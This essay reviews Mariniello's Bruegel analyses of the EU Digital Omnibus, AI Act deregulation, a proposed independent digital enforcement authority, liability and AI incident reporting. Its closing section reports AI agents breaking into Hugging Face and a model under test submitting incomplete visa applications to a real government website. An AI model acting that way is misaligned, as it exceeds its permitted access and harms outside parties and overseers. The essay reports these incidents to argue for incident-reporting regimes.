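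The Commission proposed its changes, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. They would let companies treat more data as non-personal, including some records in which a code has replaced the person's name. Developers who judge that their own system is not high-risk would no longer have to register it in a public database. The changes would also delay the duties for high-risk systems, because the technical standards meant to help companies comply did not exist yet.

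*Europe's regulatory double bind*, by Perugini, recounts that these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The part of the Omnibus on AI became law just in time to postpone them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

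That autumn, before the proposal was official, Mariniello argued in an article that the changes under discussion would endanger fundamental rights without making Europe more competitive.

### Efficiency and distribution

The day after the Commission published the Omnibus, Mariniello offered a way to judge it in Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025). He rejected the Commission's word "simplification" because it suggests that nothing of substance will change. The Commission had skipped its usual impact assessments, saying they would take too long.

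His framework tracks productivity and what he calls digital fairness. Productivity is measured as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Digital fairness covers privacy, online safety, cybersecurity and ethical standards for AI. A change in the rules has an efficiency effect if it increases the two combined, and a distributive effect if it lowers either of them. A change can have both effects.

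One of his examples is the AI Act's rule against bias in the data behind high-risk systems. He cites a 2022 study by von Zahn and colleagues, who found that removing gender bias from prediction models in online retail raised costs by 8 to 10 percent. A shop that cannot use gender predicts its customers' behaviour less well and earns less. Mariniello does not see this loss as a sign of bad drafting, because the rule exists to stop companies from profiting in that way. By contrast, if a company has to send the same report to two authorities, abolishing one report saves money without reducing anyone's protection. The AI Act does not generally class online retail as high-risk, so the study shows that fairness can be costly but not how much this rule costs.

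Mariniello complained that the Commission acknowledges only efficiency effects. He found no mention of a possible negative effect on growth in the impact assessments for 14 major digital proposals since 2019. The Commission likewise presented the Omnibus as preserving the same standard of protection. He was no more convinced by opponents of deregulation who say that strict rules build enough trust to offset their economic costs.

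Surveys suggest that Europeans value privacy more than Americans do, and he concluded that a European government that follows its voters' wishes will accept somewhat lower productivity to protect it. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had complained that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made data about 20 percent more expensive for European companies. Mariniello replied that the GDPR raises the cost of data by design, because it allows companies to process only what they need.

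The framework is better at exposing trade-offs than settling them, because productivity and fairness have no common unit. Mariniello proposed separate indicators, such as compliance costs and the exposure of personal data to abuse, but somebody still has to decide how much privacy a gain in productivity is worth. He wanted the Commission to make that choice openly.

He added that some rules can steer companies towards different technologies, as when the GDPR encouraged start-ups to develop software that protects privacy. In February 2026 he applied a similar idea to AI strategy in Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths*. He argued that the EU had more to gain from sound regulation and from adopting the best models available anywhere than from its attempt to rival the United States in building advanced models.

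### Would deregulation close the gap?

A month later, in Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), Mariniello disputed the main economic argument for the Omnibus. He argued that weaker rules were unlikely to help the EU catch up with the United States, because the rules had not caused the gap.

Part of his evidence is that Europe trailed the United States in spending on high-tech research and development before the GDPR took effect in 2018 and the AI Act followed. In 2003 Europe accounted for 22 percent of the world's spending and the United States for 55 percent. In 2013 the shares were 18 and 53 percent. Mariniello attributed the gap to industrial choices, since Europe had concentrated on sectors such as cars.

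The dates rule out these two laws as the original cause, although the EU had an earlier data protection law, from 1995, which he does not mention. But the figures end in 2013, so they cannot show whether the newer laws have since made the lag worse.

He also pointed to private investment in AI, which from 2013 to 2024 totaled $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and around $50 billion in EU countries. Most of that period came before the AI Act, which supports his argument. But investors who expect high compliance costs in Europe may fund American companies instead, so the investment gap could be partly an effect of regulation.

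Mariniello used China as an example of a country that does well in AI despite strict rules. He cited an estimate that its best models were only two months behind the American ones, even though Chinese companies must train chatbots on government-approved information and cope with frequent new decrees. This shows that a country can do well under heavy regulation, but the rules may still hold China back, because it has other advantages that could make up for them. Mariniello noted, for example, that industrial electricity in the EU cost more than twice as much as in China in 2024.

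In mid-2026, the FII Institute, a Saudi-based foundation that organises investment conferences, published *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*. The essay responds directly to Bruegel's historical argument, questioning why new regulation should be added if European research was already in trouble. It also notes that the EU had reported a tangible burden on AI start-ups. The high-risk duties had not yet begun, so this burden must have come from preparing for them, from forecasts, or from parts of the law already in force.

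The duties are extensive. Silicon Continent, a newsletter critical of EU regulation, lists them for an AI product used in education in *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* The supplier needs a system for managing risks, controls on its data, logs of what the product does, information for users and a way for humans to oversee it. The product is not allowed to infer pupils' emotions in order to adapt to their frustration, which might have been one of its most useful features.

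Mariniello conceded that rules can burden small companies disproportionately and so favour large ones. His November brief had put annual GDPR compliance costs at up to 500,000 euros for a small or medium-sized company and up to 10 million for a large organisation. The first figure is a tenth of revenue for a company with sales of 5 million euros, while the second is a thousandth for one with sales of 10 billion. He also cited evidence that markets for web technology became more concentrated after the GDPR.

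The critics are therefore right that the burden matters to individual start-ups, and Mariniello's figures cannot show that it is small. He has better grounds for doubting that lighter rules would close the gap with the United States, where investment is more than nine times as large. His Bruegel colleague Bertin Martens instead criticised the Omnibus for doing too little. In Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), Martens wrote that the plans would create new inconsistencies and fall far short of the reform that digital services need.

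### An independent enforcer

Mariniello doubted that the Commission could resist American pressure to weaken its enforcement of digital rules. In August 2025 Donald Trump had threatened sanctions against EU officials who enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on illegal content and systemic risks on online platforms. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements, so it can be tempted to offer softer enforcement in return for lower tariffs. In Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), published that September, Mariniello called for an independent body to take over the Commission's digital enforcement. He named the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act among the laws that had made the Commission so powerful. He also worried that the Commission might instead punish American companies to help European ones.

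He developed the idea in March 2026 in Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority*. He acknowledged that there was no evidence yet that the three laws had been wrongly enforced. The Commission had taken only three infringement decisions, against Apple, Meta and X. But it had given way to American pressure before, for example when it suspended work on a digital levy in 2021.

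Mariniello used a small game between the EU and the United States to show how independence would help. He used letters for the gains and losses, but with illustrative numbers, the EU gains 3 from enforcing its rules and the US loses 2. If the US imposes a tariff, the EU loses 5 and the US loses 4 in the resulting trade war.

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
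| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, the EU does better by enforcing, whatever the US does. It gets 3 instead of 0, or −2 instead of −5. The US always does better without a tariff. The EU therefore enforces, and the US does not retaliate.

Suppose the US commits itself to a tariff whenever the EU enforces. The EU then gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it stops enforcing. An independent agency takes this choice away from the Commission. Enforcement goes ahead regardless, and the US gets −6 with a tariff and −2 without one. Since the tariff can no longer stop enforcement, the US should drop it, and the EU gets 3.

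This last step may fail. The threat was credible only because the US was willing to hurt itself, and a government willing to do that might also retaliate against an agency. The EU would then get −2 a year, which is worse than giving in. Mariniello expected the US to find retaliation too damaging to keep up. But if the US kept retaliating for two years, the EU would lose 4 and need two more years of undisturbed enforcement to come out ahead.

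The assumed losses may also be wrong. If an American president values tariffs for their revenue or their popularity at home, the US may gain from imposing them, and the EU's choice of enforcer will make no difference. Even with an agency, the US could press EU governments to change the law or threaten the agency's staff. Under Mariniello's plan, the Commission could also keep the power to decide which platforms the agency supervises, so it would still have something to bargain with.

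He gave the example of Ofcom, Britain's independent regulator, which opened an investigation into X. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation. Mariniello considered the threat empty because the British government cannot stop Ofcom. Ofcom's independence did not prevent the threat, and the episode is too recent to show that such threats fail.

An agency has drawbacks too, and they led Mariniello to different conclusions about the three laws. He thought they were too great for the DMA for now. Its enforcers work closely with the Commission's competition officials, and separating them could lead to badly coordinated investigations or two penalties for one offence. Another obstacle was the Meroni doctrine, from a 1958 court ruling, which bars the Commission from handing broad political discretion to an outside body. The courts have relaxed this limit, but an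 agency enforcing the DMA would be the most exposed to a legal challenge.

The legal risk is lower for the AI Act, because much of the work is checking whether products meet set requirements. Here Mariniello objected that the law keeps changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators rushed them in after the release of ChatGPT. The Omnibus then proposed further changes before the Act was fully in force. Moving the experts to an agency would deprive the Commission of their knowledge while it was still rewriting the rules. The AI Act itself requires the Commission to consider in 2029 whether an agency is needed.

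The DSA attracts the most political pressure because it touches on free speech. In July 2025 Republican-led staff of a US congressional committee called it a tool of global censorship, and in January 2026 the Polish president vetoed the national law that would have implemented it. Its text is also unlikely to change soon, and Commission guidance increasingly spells out what platforms must do, so an agency would have less discretion. Mariniello therefore recommended an agency for the DSA alone. He estimated that it would need 200 to 250 staff to supervise 21 very large platforms and search engines, and would take three to four years to set up. Even if work had started in 2026, the agency would not have been ready until 2029 or 2030, when Trump's term will have ended or be about to end.

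This clearly narrows his September position. He had already recognised that an outside agency would have less influence on new laws, but thought that political pressure outweighed every such drawback. By March he held that view only for the DSA, though he left open the possibility of an agency for the AI Act once its rules settle.

### Harm after deployment

Most of the AI Act's requirements depend on the risk that a system poses when people use it as intended. In his March article on deregulation, Mariniello pointed out that this leaves a gap for harmful uses that nobody expected. He mentioned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The final Omnibus bans the fake-nude apps from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). However, this ban was written after the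 harm had appeared, and it does not help with the next unexpected use.

His June 2026 policy brief, *The right balance*, gave a more general answer, proposing lighter ex-ante duties in exchange for stronger monitoring, judicial review and liability. He had already questioned one of those duties in November 2025, the requirement that high-risk systems be accurate. He argued that developers compete fiercely on accuracy, so the market should reward it without a legal requirement.

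Liability is the harder part of this exchange. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring algorithm must discover the error and then prove it, often with records that only the company holds. *Europe struggles to address AI liability*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, warns that many people with valid claims never bring them, or spend years fighting over evidence. Individual sums are usually small, and national laws differ on what a claimant has to prove. The Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier but abandoned it in February 2025. Calls for a law had resumed by October 2026, and Jahangir (2026) discussed them with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

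The order of reform therefore matters, because if the EU lightens the early duties first and never passes a liability law, people lose one protection without gaining the other. By the summer of 2026, the Omnibus had already given companies more time. On 16 September, Mariniello argued in *Europe still needs to do more to provide real artificial intelligence reassurance* that rules built around assessment before sale were not enough, and that more supervision and liability were also needed to address harm after deployment.

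Supervisors also need to know when AI systems fail. On 9 November 2026 Mariniello proposed that Europe lead a global compact on reporting AI incidents. According to Bruegel's summary, the compact's "common floor" for sharing information about AI failures would improve safety and could help offset major risks.

Several incidents had made this subject pressing. In one, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the AI Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, reports in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that Californian officials said the same incident fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A common minimum standard could remove such differences, but it would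 not by itself ensure that anyone investigates. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation even after a report.

Governments were also moving toward incident reporting. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real US government website. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes how the White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Twelve days before Mariniello's article, EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) covered a similar plan from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The plan would begin with shared incident categories and secure reporting, and would include near misses as well as failures. Finland and Norway said that expert talks would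 follow, but nobody set a timetable.
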